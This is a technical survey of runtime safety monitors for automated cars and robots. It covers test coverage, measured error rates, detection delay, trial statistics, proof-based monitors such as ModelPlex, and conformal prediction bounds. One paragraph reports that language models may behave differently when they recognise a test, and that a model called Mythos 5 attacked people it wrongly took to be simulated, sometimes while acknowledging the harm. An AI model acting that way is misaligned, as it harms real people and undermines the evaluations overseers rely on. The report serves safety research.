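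If the qualitative monitor's verdicts are taken as correct, the quantitative monitor had a safety gain of 2.70%, a residual hazard of zero and an availability cost of 96.62% on the A2. With only 77 stored situations, it did hardly better than an alarm that is always on, which would have had the same safety gain and residual hazard and an availability cost of 97.30%.

Even the 2.70% is uncertain, because nobody checked those moments by hand. The problems with ramps and lane markings could account for some of them.

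### Seven tests from the A2 log

The team next built seven tests from the A2 log, with an average of ten other vehicles in each. These tests increased the number of situations in the set from 77 to 369 and coverage of the A2 drive from 0.68% (2.4 seconds) to 10.37% (about 37 seconds).

The team measured this gain on the same recording that the tests came from, so it does not show how well the larger set would cover another drive. Mauritz reports no result for the larger set on the A39 recording, which was available and would have been a fairer test.

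The assistant also broke rules in three of the seven tests. The team kept the situations from those tests because it had so few tests and could not repair the assistant. They supplied 100 of the 356 new entries before the team removed duplicates. The 10.37% is therefore the share of moments that resemble a simulated situation, including situations from simulations in which the car misbehaved.

Even tests built from this drive left almost 90% of it uncovered. One reason is that the team simulated only one possible version of each logged scene, so the simulated traffic soon diverged from the logged traffic.

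Mauritz observes that new situations appeared less often as the drives went on, and suggests that tests could eventually cover motorway traffic well enough. He expects urban roads to keep producing new situations. Two recordings of about six minutes each are too short to show whether tests could cover even motorway traffic, and he says that a study with a large fleet would be desirable.

### Keeping some drives aside

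A better design would build the tests from some drives and measure coverage on others. The team should hold back whole drives rather than randomly chosen moments, because each moment in a drive is nearly identical to those just before and after it.

Developers of learned monitors already test them on held-back data. The runway study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used images of 22 runways for training, five others for adjustments and 79 others for testing. Advani and colleagues kept all frames from one driving scene together and fixed every alarm threshold before using the held-back data. A lane-change team could do the same by holding back recordings from separate days and motorways.

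*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) measured a similar cycle of finding and filling gaps, but on separate test scenarios. Its monitor learns in a simulator to predict a collision within the next three seconds from the internal signals of Apollo, an open-source driving system. A search program looks for scenarios in which the monitor is wrong, and the researchers retrain the monitor on those scenarios.

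The reported F1 score combines the share of dangerous moments the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Retraining raised the score from 28.4% to 32.7% on a motorway where other cars cut in, and from 64.8% to 64.9% at a junction. Retraining on randomly chosen scenarios gave 31.3% and 63.8%. The gains are much less striking than a fifteenfold rise in coverage, but they apply to scenarios that were not in the monitor's training data. The test scenarios used the same two road layouts with different speeds and timings, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform on other layouts.

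### Deciding what counts as a missed violation

To count the violations a monitor missed, a team needs a standard of correctness independent of the monitor. Such a standard is hard to establish. In the 24 tests, the engineers overlooked three errors that the monitor found.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) used human labels and checked how far people agreed on them. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Their monitor uses a second AI model to check whether the path carries out the manoeuvre in the explanation. This resembles the qualitative monitor, except that the driving model writes its own requirement each time.

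Two annotators independently labelled ten plans and agreed every time on whether the path was safe and whether it matched the text. Agreement was lower on plans from hazardous scenes, where a second annotator accepted 17 of 18 safety labels but only 14 of 18 labels for matching the text. If people disagree on four of 18 cases, a monitor whose verdicts differ from one person's labels on four cases may not be making errors. Two engineers should therefore label each drive without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and the team should report how often the engineers disagree.

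Real violations are rare, so the team would also have to create some. It could replace the assistant's target point with one in a forbidden lane and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor caught all 59 of 59 such violations, the team could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations of that kind. The monitor might still miss other kinds that the team didn't think to insert.

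### Error rates in recent evaluations

Aslam and colleagues leave such measurements for the newer Clausthal monitors to future tests on public roads. Several other groups published error rates in 2026 for monitors of cars and robot arms:

| Evaluation | What the researchers tested | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Simulated car, 100 motorway and 177 junction scenarios | 47% and 76% of moments in the last three seconds before a collision | About 5% of safe moments |
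| Yu and colleagues | 100 paths planned by a driving model | 7 of 9 unsafe paths | 18 of 91 safe paths |

These are the results for the best monitor in each study. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with three others at the same target rate of false alarms, which is the fairest way to rank monitors. On the motorway, a simple estimate of the time to collision caught 23% of the dangerous moments, safe-distance rules caught 32%, and SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar camera images, caught 31%.

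The simulation data contain about 20 moments per second, so a false alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every second on average, or fewer but longer ones if they cluster. A team planning for remote operators needs to know the number of separate alarms per hour.

The study by Yu and colleagues has a different weakness: it is small. The monitor caught seven of nine unsafe paths, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 45% to 94%. The 100 paths also exclude 50 plans that the researchers left out because their text was unreliable, for example because it described a vehicle in the wrong lane. Those plans included eight of the 17 unsafe paths the researchers had found. A monitor in a car would have to deal with such plans too.

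Both studies include SelfOracle. In the second, one version caught three of the nine unsafe paths and another caught none. Results from one study cannot be applied to the other, because one defines danger as an approaching collision and the other as a path that a person considers hazardous.

Physical tests are smaller still. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports false alarms in 13% of a robot's successful attempts at two household tasks. There were apparently only eight successes per task, so this could mean two false alarms in 16 successful attempts. The probability that a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.00). But the researchers chose the monitor before fitting it to any data, so they could not pick whichever version happened to do best.

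Even in a large study, monitors can give more false alarms than intended. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of several robot monitors to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. On new attempts, the rate was about 7% for a monitor that checks whether the arm is still making progress and 26.5% for one that reads the network's internal values. A team should therefore report the rate it measured on held-back drives rather than the rate it aimed for.

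### Measuring delay

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a common definition of detection time as the moment of the first alarm in a failed attempt. Any alarm during such an attempt counts as a successful detection, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In simulated tasks, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* found that 29 to 38% of one monitor's alarms came before the failure began, compared with 7 to 21% for another. Some of these early alarms may be real warnings, and others may be false alarms that happened to occur in an attempt that later failed.

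Average detection times can also mislead if they leave out missed failures. Suppose one monitor detects all ten failures in a test, each 60% of the way through the run, while another detects two at 20% and misses the other eight. The second monitor would look three times as fast. *ReAP* (2026) avoids this by counting each missed failure as a detection at the very end of the run, so the first monitor averages 0.6 and the second 0.84.

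A team can measure delay more directly by changing the conditions at a known moment. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a delay of 8.2 time steps when the monitor has a full description of the changed conditions, and 12.4 when it has none. The second figure applies to untested situations, which nobody can describe in advance.

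The number of alarms in a row the car waits for also matters, because it can reverse the ranking of two monitors. In the motorway scenarios of Cheng and colleagues, SelfOracle warned of 97% of collisions and their own monitor of 81% if a single alarm was enough. If the car waited for ten alarms in a row, about half a second, SelfOracle warned of 12% and their monitor of 35%.

When three alarms in a row were required, the monitor warned of the motorway collisions it detected an average of 2.3 seconds ahead. In the earlier timing budget, switching controllers and building up brake pressure took 0.4 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² for the remaining 1.9 seconds would slow a car from 30 to about 18.5 m/s. That might avoid a collision with a moving vehicle but not with a stationary one.

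### Whether acting on the alarm helps

An accurate monitor can still make the overall outcome worse if its alarms come late or the response to them takes too much time or effort. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this effect for simulated robot arms. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops, someone resets the scene, and the robot tries again.

In one group of tasks, about 14% of attempts failed, all by reaching the time limit of 220 steps. The progress monitor caught 88% of these failures, on average at step 133. Each catch saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset. Each false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again, and so cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures. To break even, the monitor could raise false alarms in only about 1% of successful attempts, but it raised them in 7%. Even a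 detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even at only about 3%.

A gentler response to alarms, in which the robot released the object, pulled back and continued, reduced the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. On the two main groups of tasks, though, no monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening.

The study also shows why a monitor should be compared with simple baselines. Every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps alone could perfectly separate failures from successes once the attempts were over. A timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 had a lower cost than the progress monitor. Even when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reversed the progress monitor's scores, it beat random alarms. For a lane-change monitor, the permanent alarm is one such baseline, and an alarm based only on the number of nearby vehicles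 would be another.

The 1% limit accounts for time but not damage, so it does not apply to cars, where one caught error may prevent a death. The same kind of comparison is still useful for them. On the A2, the quantitative monitor flagged about 36 correct moments for every incorrect one. Responding to every flag makes sense only if catching one error justifies about 36 needless responses. That may be true if the response is to record the scene or slow slightly, but it is very unlikely to be true of an emergency stop.

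## Deciding when matching behaviour may be treated as safe

Two arguments could justify Mauritz's rule that a permitted action in a tested situation may be treated as safe.

There are two arguments for treating an action as safe, one based on the rules and one based on the tests. Under the argument from rules, a permitted action is safe, even in a situation that nobody tested, if the requirements are complete, the inputs are true and the abstraction is sound. Under the argument from tests, an action is safe, even if the requirements have gaps, if the function acted safely in an equivalent situation and is doing the same thing now. The monitor can't confirm that the function is doing the same thing, because the tested-situation set contains no actions. The argument from tests therefore needs extra premises about the function and the simulator.

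### Seven premises and how they fail

| Premise | Example of a failure | How it would show | Best available reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test verdict was right | The car passed a cyclist with 40 cm to spare and the engineer didn't notice | Clearances in the stored test data | Have two people judge each test, and judge old tests again when a rule changes |
| The requirements are complete enough | They do not mention balls | A near miss with no alarm | Trace each such near miss to the missing rule or term |
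| The simulation was realistic | Simulated tyres grip better than real ones | Longer braking distances on a test track | Repeat a sample of the simulated tests on the track |
| The inputs are true | Perception misses a cyclist | The cyclist first appears in the object list 8 m away | Compare independent sensors |
| The function is unchanged | An update alters the planner | The software version differs from the one in the test record | Reject the record for any other version |
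| The abstraction merges only equivalent cases | A vehicle 3 m behind gets the same description as one 60 m behind | Two recordings with one abstract description, one safe and one not | Test the hardest cases in each abstract situation |
| Hidden state and history do not matter | The planner keeps a lorry in memory for two seconds after it has gone | The same input gives different outputs on replay | Start tests from different histories, or add the stored data to the abstract situation |

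Both arguments depend on correct inputs and a sound abstraction, so failures in either are the most damaging. If perception misses a cyclist, the rules permit the car to pull out and the perceived scene matches a test on an empty street. Comparing sensors is the best defence, although several perception models can make the same mistake.

The tests can make up for a missing rule, as on the street with a van on each side, but not for a missing term, such as "ball", which does not appear in the requirements.

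Most of the failures in the table set off no alarm and are usually found only when somebody examines recordings or runs a comparison. A team should therefore search its recordings for near misses in which the action was permitted and the situation had been tested, because each one proves that at least one premise was false.

The premises' failure rates can also add up. If each of the seven fails in up to 1% of moments, at least one could fail in up to 7%.

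### Whether one test covers a whole class

An abstract situation stands for a class of detailed inputs, but the monitor marks it as tested after a single passed test. This is reasonable if engineers know enough about the function to identify and test the hardest case in the class. Suppose a planner always brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as an obstacle comes into view. If it stops in time from 20 m/s with the obstacle 40 m away, it will also stop in time from that speed with the obstacle 60 m away.

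That conclusion depends on a model of how the planner works. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) make the general point that without a model, a test shows nothing beyond the case tested. The quantitative monitor has no such model because it treats the function as a black box.

The hardest case may also be one that testers don't expect, such as an obstacle that is farther away. Suppose the planner chooses its braking rate once, when the obstacle comes into view. It brakes at 6 m/s² for obstacles within 45 m and at 4 m/s² for those farther away. From 20 m/s, the car stops after 33 m at the higher rate and 50 m at the lower one, so it passes a test with the obstacle at 40 m but hits an obstacle at 46 m. If the abstraction describes every obstacle within 100 m as NEAR, the two situations match, and the successful test at 40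 m is wrongly taken as evidence that the situation at 46 m is safe.

Matching tested behaviour is also weaker evidence of safety when a function's behaviour varies from run to run. A planner may break ties at random, or its result may depend on which of two messages arrives first. If it makes a dangerous choice one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single test, after which the monitor treats the situation as tested. Repeating the test with the same input would expose the variation.

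An engineer can look for the 45 m threshold in ordinary code, but a learned function such as a neural network has no short list of thresholds to read. Its output can change sharply between two inputs that seem alike to a person, and those changes need not match the categories in the requirements. The best available response is to test many detailed inputs from each class.

Some systems may also behave differently because they recognise a test. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes this problem in language models and has built a more realistic test environment in which the models consider the possibility of a test much less often. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October 2026 investigation of Anthropic's model, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were simulated.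 But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about being in a test does not fully explain the attacks.

### How many passed trials a low failure rate requires

Suppose the function fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give an unbroken run of passes at least 5% of the time is:

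*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

| Trials, all passed | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Without a model, one passed test does not rule out a function that fails 19 times out of 20. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If 1,000 cars each meet the situation ten times a day, that rate means an average of one failure a day.

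Mauritz's first set contained 77 tested situations. Running 30,000 trials of each would require 2.3 million trials. His tests lasted 37 seconds on average, so at that length the trials would take 2.7 years of simulated driving, or about a day on 1,000 computers running in real time. That is feasible, but no engineer could judge so many tests, so the verdicts would depend entirely on the automatic rules.

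A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the team corrects the function instead, it has to restart the count because the earlier trials tested a different function.

The trials must also be a random sample of what the car will meet. Suppose the assistant fails only when a vehicle is less than 3 m behind, and the team draws distances evenly between 0 and 150 m. The failure rate in the trials is then 2%, but the rate on the road could differ because real traffic does not spread vehicles evenly. A set of 100 such trials would also miss the fault 13% of the time, while a single test at 2 m would find it. A team therefore needs chosen hard cases to find faults, as well as random trials to estimate the failure rate.

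Independence is the condition that teams are most likely to break. Mauritz's monitor made about 28 checks a second, so an uneventful drive of 18 minutes yields 30,000 passed checks. If these counted as independent trials, one short drive would establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. For *N* moments from drives of *m* moments each, survey statistics offers a rough correction:

effective number of trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

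Here *r* is the correlation between the results at two moments of the same drive. With 30 drives of 1,000 moments each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 moments are equivalent to about 60 independent trials, which puts the limit on the failure rate at 5%. Mauritz's two road recordings contain a few seconds in tested situations, equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

In Ishii's experiments with Autoware, the upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. In the simpler simulator, with margins of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the car stayed within all the limits in roughly 2,300 stretches of driving and reached its waypoint in every one of them. Counting each stretch as a trial gives an upper bound of about 0.13% on failures to reach the waypoint. But a new stretch began every 50 recorded steps, so stretches could overlap, and they all came from 156 routes. Counting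 each route as one trial gives about 1.9%. Seven more routes produced no recordings because planning or control failed, so both figures cover only the drives that got far enough to record.

### Checking that the car still fits a proved model

A proof can cover every input in a class, including inputs that nobody tested. But it applies to a mathematical model, and a real car may behave differently from it. In *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), engineers first prove that the model is safe, and a monitor then checks during operation that the observed behaviour fits the model.

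The proof establishes a statement of this form:

*φ* → [*α*\*]*ψ*

If the starting condition *φ* holds, then the safety condition *ψ* holds after every possible run of *α*\*. Here *α* is one control cycle, a decision followed by the resulting motion, and the star means any number of repetitions. The monitor's question is about two successive measurements, *x* and *x*⁺:

⟨*α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺)

This is true if at least one run of the cycle leads from the first measurement to the second. The model contains choices and differential equations, which would be slow to work through in a moving car. The proof program KeYmaera X therefore reduces the question in advance to a formula of ordinary arithmetic, so the car only has to insert numbers. KeYmaera X also proves that the formula is strict enough.

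Here is a small constructed example. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance *d* and speed *v*. A control cycle lasts at most *T* = 0.1 s, the car can accelerate by at most *A* = 2 m/s², and the model assumes that its brakes deliver *b* = 6 m/s². The safety condition is *d* ≥ 0. The proof uses a stronger condition, that the car can still stop in time:

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

The controller may choose any acceleration between −*b* and *A* if

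*d* ≥ *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*)

and otherwise it must brake at *b*. The right-hand side is the distance the car covers in one cycle of full acceleration, plus its braking distance from the speed it then has.

The proof has two cases:

1. If the controller has a free choice, no permitted acceleration can take the car farther or make it faster in one cycle than full acceleration would. The car can therefore still stop in time at the end of the cycle.
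2. If the car brakes at *b*, the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the car can still stop in time.

Since the condition survives every cycle, it holds for any number of cycles.

At 20 m/s, the controller needs 36.0 m for a free choice. ModelPlex produces three monitors from such a model:

- The *controller monitor* checks each decision before it takes effect. At 40 m, it accepts a request to accelerate. At 35 m, it accepts only full braking and replaces any other command.
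- The *model monitor* compares the next measurement with what the model allows. After 0.1 s of braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be 19.4 m/s.
- The *prediction monitor* checks that the car would still meet the proof's condition at the next cycle if its motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

Mitsch and Platzer reject monitoring the safety condition itself because an alarm would come only once the system was already unsafe. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m left still satisfies *d* ≥ 0, but it needs 33 m to stop.

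### When the model is wrong

Suppose the car is on the slippery road from the earlier braking example, where its brakes deliver only 2.9 m/s². The car is 35 m from the obstacle and brakes fully. After 0.1 s, its speed is 19.7 m/s instead of 19.4 m/s. A model monitor with a tolerance of 0.1 m/s raises an alarm at once, but the car needs another 66 m to stop and has only 33 m left. It hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h.

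The prediction monitor does not solve this, because it predicts only as far as the next cycle and the road stays slippery after that. The team has to put the weaker braking into the model. With *b* = 2.9 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 72 m before its controller can choose freely. Mitsch and Platzer note that no guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the model without bound.

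Their 2018 paper extends the method to sensor and actuator errors. For example, if the distance reading may be wrong by 1 m, the controller needs a reading of 37 m instead of 36 m. Quantities the car cannot measure at all are harder to handle, because the monitor has to infer them from quantities it can measure, as when a small difference in speed reveals that the brakes are weak.

ModelPlex's controller monitor checks every decision, whatever produced it, so the proof remains valid even if the function is updated, makes random choices or has hidden memory. One passed test also no longer has to represent a whole class. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the method to a neural network for this reason. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) similarly uses a proved model of train braking to block unsafe actions by a system that learns.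 The inputs must still be correct, and the safety condition must cover what matters, so a proof that the car never hits the obstacle ahead is not enough if there is a cyclist beside it.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, prove a rule for following another car in the same lane. With *v*₁ for the rear car's speed, *v*₂ for the front car's speed and *ρ* for the reaction time, the minimum gap is the larger of zero and

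*v*₁*ρ* + *Aρ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *Aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

The rear car may accelerate at up to *A* while it reacts, and must then brake at *b*₁ or more. The front car brakes at no more than *b*₂. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s, *A* = 2 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s², the required gap is 39 m when *b*₁ is 6 m/s² and 79 m when it is 4 m/s². The proof covers every combination of speeds and every driving style within these limits, but not a front car that runs into a lorry and stops almost instantly. Strauss and Mitsch also use the derived monitors in simulation to measure how close each test comes to the limits.

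A proof about the wrong model does not show that the real system is safe. Platzer (2019) notes in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming a file with a proof about a bouncing ball to "car" does not make a car safer. His model of the ball assumes that it loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof shows that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball violates the monitors because it rebounds more slowly than the model assumes. It still stays below its starting height, so the violation reveals a false assumption but no danger. A model that allows for lost speed would fix this.

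The running code can also differ from the formula. ModelPlex formulas use exact numbers, but processors round, so a distance just under the limit might pass as sufficient. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) calculate with intervals that contain the exact value, and prove that the translation from model to machine code preserves safety. They tried this on a robot that may drive only if the nearest obstacle is at least as far away as the robot could travel in one control cycle at top speed. At 0.5 m/s and 0.2 s per cycle, that is 10 cm. The method still relies on some software that has not been proved correct, including the program that solves the arithmetic.

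Ishii, who derived the Autoware monitor by hand along the same lines, reports how often the proof applies. With margins of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the car met the starting conditions and all the limits in 84% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in a more detailed one. The proof does not cover the other stretches, although the car still reached the waypoint in some of them.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

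Instead of checking every movement against a model, a team can monitor the assumptions that the proof depends on. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. They list six assumptions behind its safety proof:

1. The vehicle's true state is among the starting states that the proof covers.
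2. The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts.
3. The error in the distance to an obstacle stays within a bound.
4. The errors in the distance and direction to the pipeline stay within bounds.
5. The detector misses no obstacle.
6. The detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

Assumptions 1, 2 and 4 always matter. Ruchkin and colleagues reason that when the detector reports an obstacle, it cannot be missing one, so assumption 5 is irrelevant. When it reports none, assumptions 3 and 6 are irrelevant. Ignoring the irrelevant assumptions in each case avoids needless alarms.

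The printed formula, however, swaps assumptions 5 and 6. A monitor built from it would check for missed obstacles only when the detector had already found one. The reasoning also assumes there is only one obstacle, but a detector that reports a rock may still miss a second rock behind it.

A mission can stay safe even when an assumption fails. For example, a strong current may push the vehicle off its predicted path with no obstacle nearby. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore want each monitor to give a probability that its assumption holds, and they treat the combined probability as a lower limit on the probability that the mission is safe. This works only if the list of assumptions is complete and the probabilities are accurate.

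Combining the probabilities is difficult because the assumptions can fail together. Murky water, for instance, can cause both missed obstacles and wrong distances. Suppose five assumptions matter and each has a 98% chance of holding. The probability that all five hold can range from 90%, if no two ever fail together, to 98%, if all five always do. Multiplying the five figures gives about 90%, but doesn't account for how often the assumptions fail together.

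The proposal reports no experiments. A later paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), looks for assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and relevant to safety. It divides assumptions that are hard to monitor as a whole into parts that existing monitors can check. In the braking example, a timer could easily check that each cycle lasts at most 0.1 s, but an estimate of friction would be much less certain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that monitors cannot observe every verified property directly, so some proved properties have no usable check.

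### Statistical bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no model of the physics. It takes any program that makes predictions and uses its past errors to put a margin around each new one. For a prediction about a quantity *y* from an input *x*, it produces a set of values *C*(*x*) such that

P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *δ* is the share of misses the team accepts. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the common "split" version, which measures the errors on data kept out of training.

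Suppose a program predicts a car's stopping distance. The team makes 99 separate test stops, calculates how far each prediction was from the actual distance, and sorts these errors. For *δ* = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error, because 95% of (99 + 1) is 95. If that error is 4 m, the actual distance in a new stop will be within 4 m of the prediction with at least 95% probability. When the program predicts 34 m, the monitor allows for 38 m and raises an alarm if the obstacle is closer than that.

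The errors may follow any distribution, and the program may even be a poor neural network, although poor predictions lead to wide margins. The essential assumption is that the new stop is *exchangeable* with the test stops. Roughly, it must come from the same conditions, so that its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Successive frames of one drive are not exchangeable with those of a new drive, for the same reason that they are not independent trials.

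The guarantee is an average over all stops. If one stop in 20 is on snow, the margin could be too small on every snowy stop and the monitor would still be right 95% of the time. Guaranteeing a very low miss rate also takes a lot of data. For *δ* = 1 in 10,000, the team needs at least 9,999 test stops before the method gives any finite margin.

Several recent papers use conformal prediction in runtime monitors. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines it with a prediction model and a comparison with the most similar known cases. It also suggests adding models of how people react, which would matter when a pilot is in control. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) covers systems whose behaviour may develop in several distinct ways, such as a car that could turn left or right. For such a car, a single margin around the average prediction would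 be wide and centred on a path the car is unlikely to take.

The 2026 paper on signal temporal logic describes a monitor that puts margins around a whole predicted path and calculates how well the worst path within them satisfies a requirement. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from a parked van. If the predicted clearance is 1.5 m and the margin is 0.6 m, the worst case is 0.9 m. This is 0.1 m too close, so the monitor triggers a safety override before the car reaches the van.

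### When conditions shift

*When Environments Shift* (2026) states that the guarantees no longer hold once conditions differ from those in the data. If all 99 test stops were on dry roads, the monitor would still report 95% confidence on a road where the car needs twice the predicted distance to stop, even though the 4 m margin would be too small.

One remedy is to widen the margins in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* assumes a limit on how far the new conditions differ from the old ones. The simplest measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. The guaranteed probability can fall by at most this distance. The paper therefore calibrates for 98% to keep a 95% guarantee after a shift of up to 0.03.

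This remedy works only for small shifts. If 6% of a car's drives take place on snow and none of the test stops did, the distance is at least 0.06. The team would then have to calibrate for 101%, which is impossible, so no finite margin is wide enough. Someone also has to choose the limit before knowing what the shift will be. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) addresses the harder case in which the shift is unknown.

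In *When Environments Shift*, the system instead measures something that explains the change, such as traffic density. A generative model trained on data from different densities produces artificial examples for the current density, and the planner calculates its margins from them. The paper reports safe behaviour under various shifts in a simulator. The method depends on measuring the right quantity and on realistic artificial data. If a car measures only traffic density, its new margins will not account for a slippery road.
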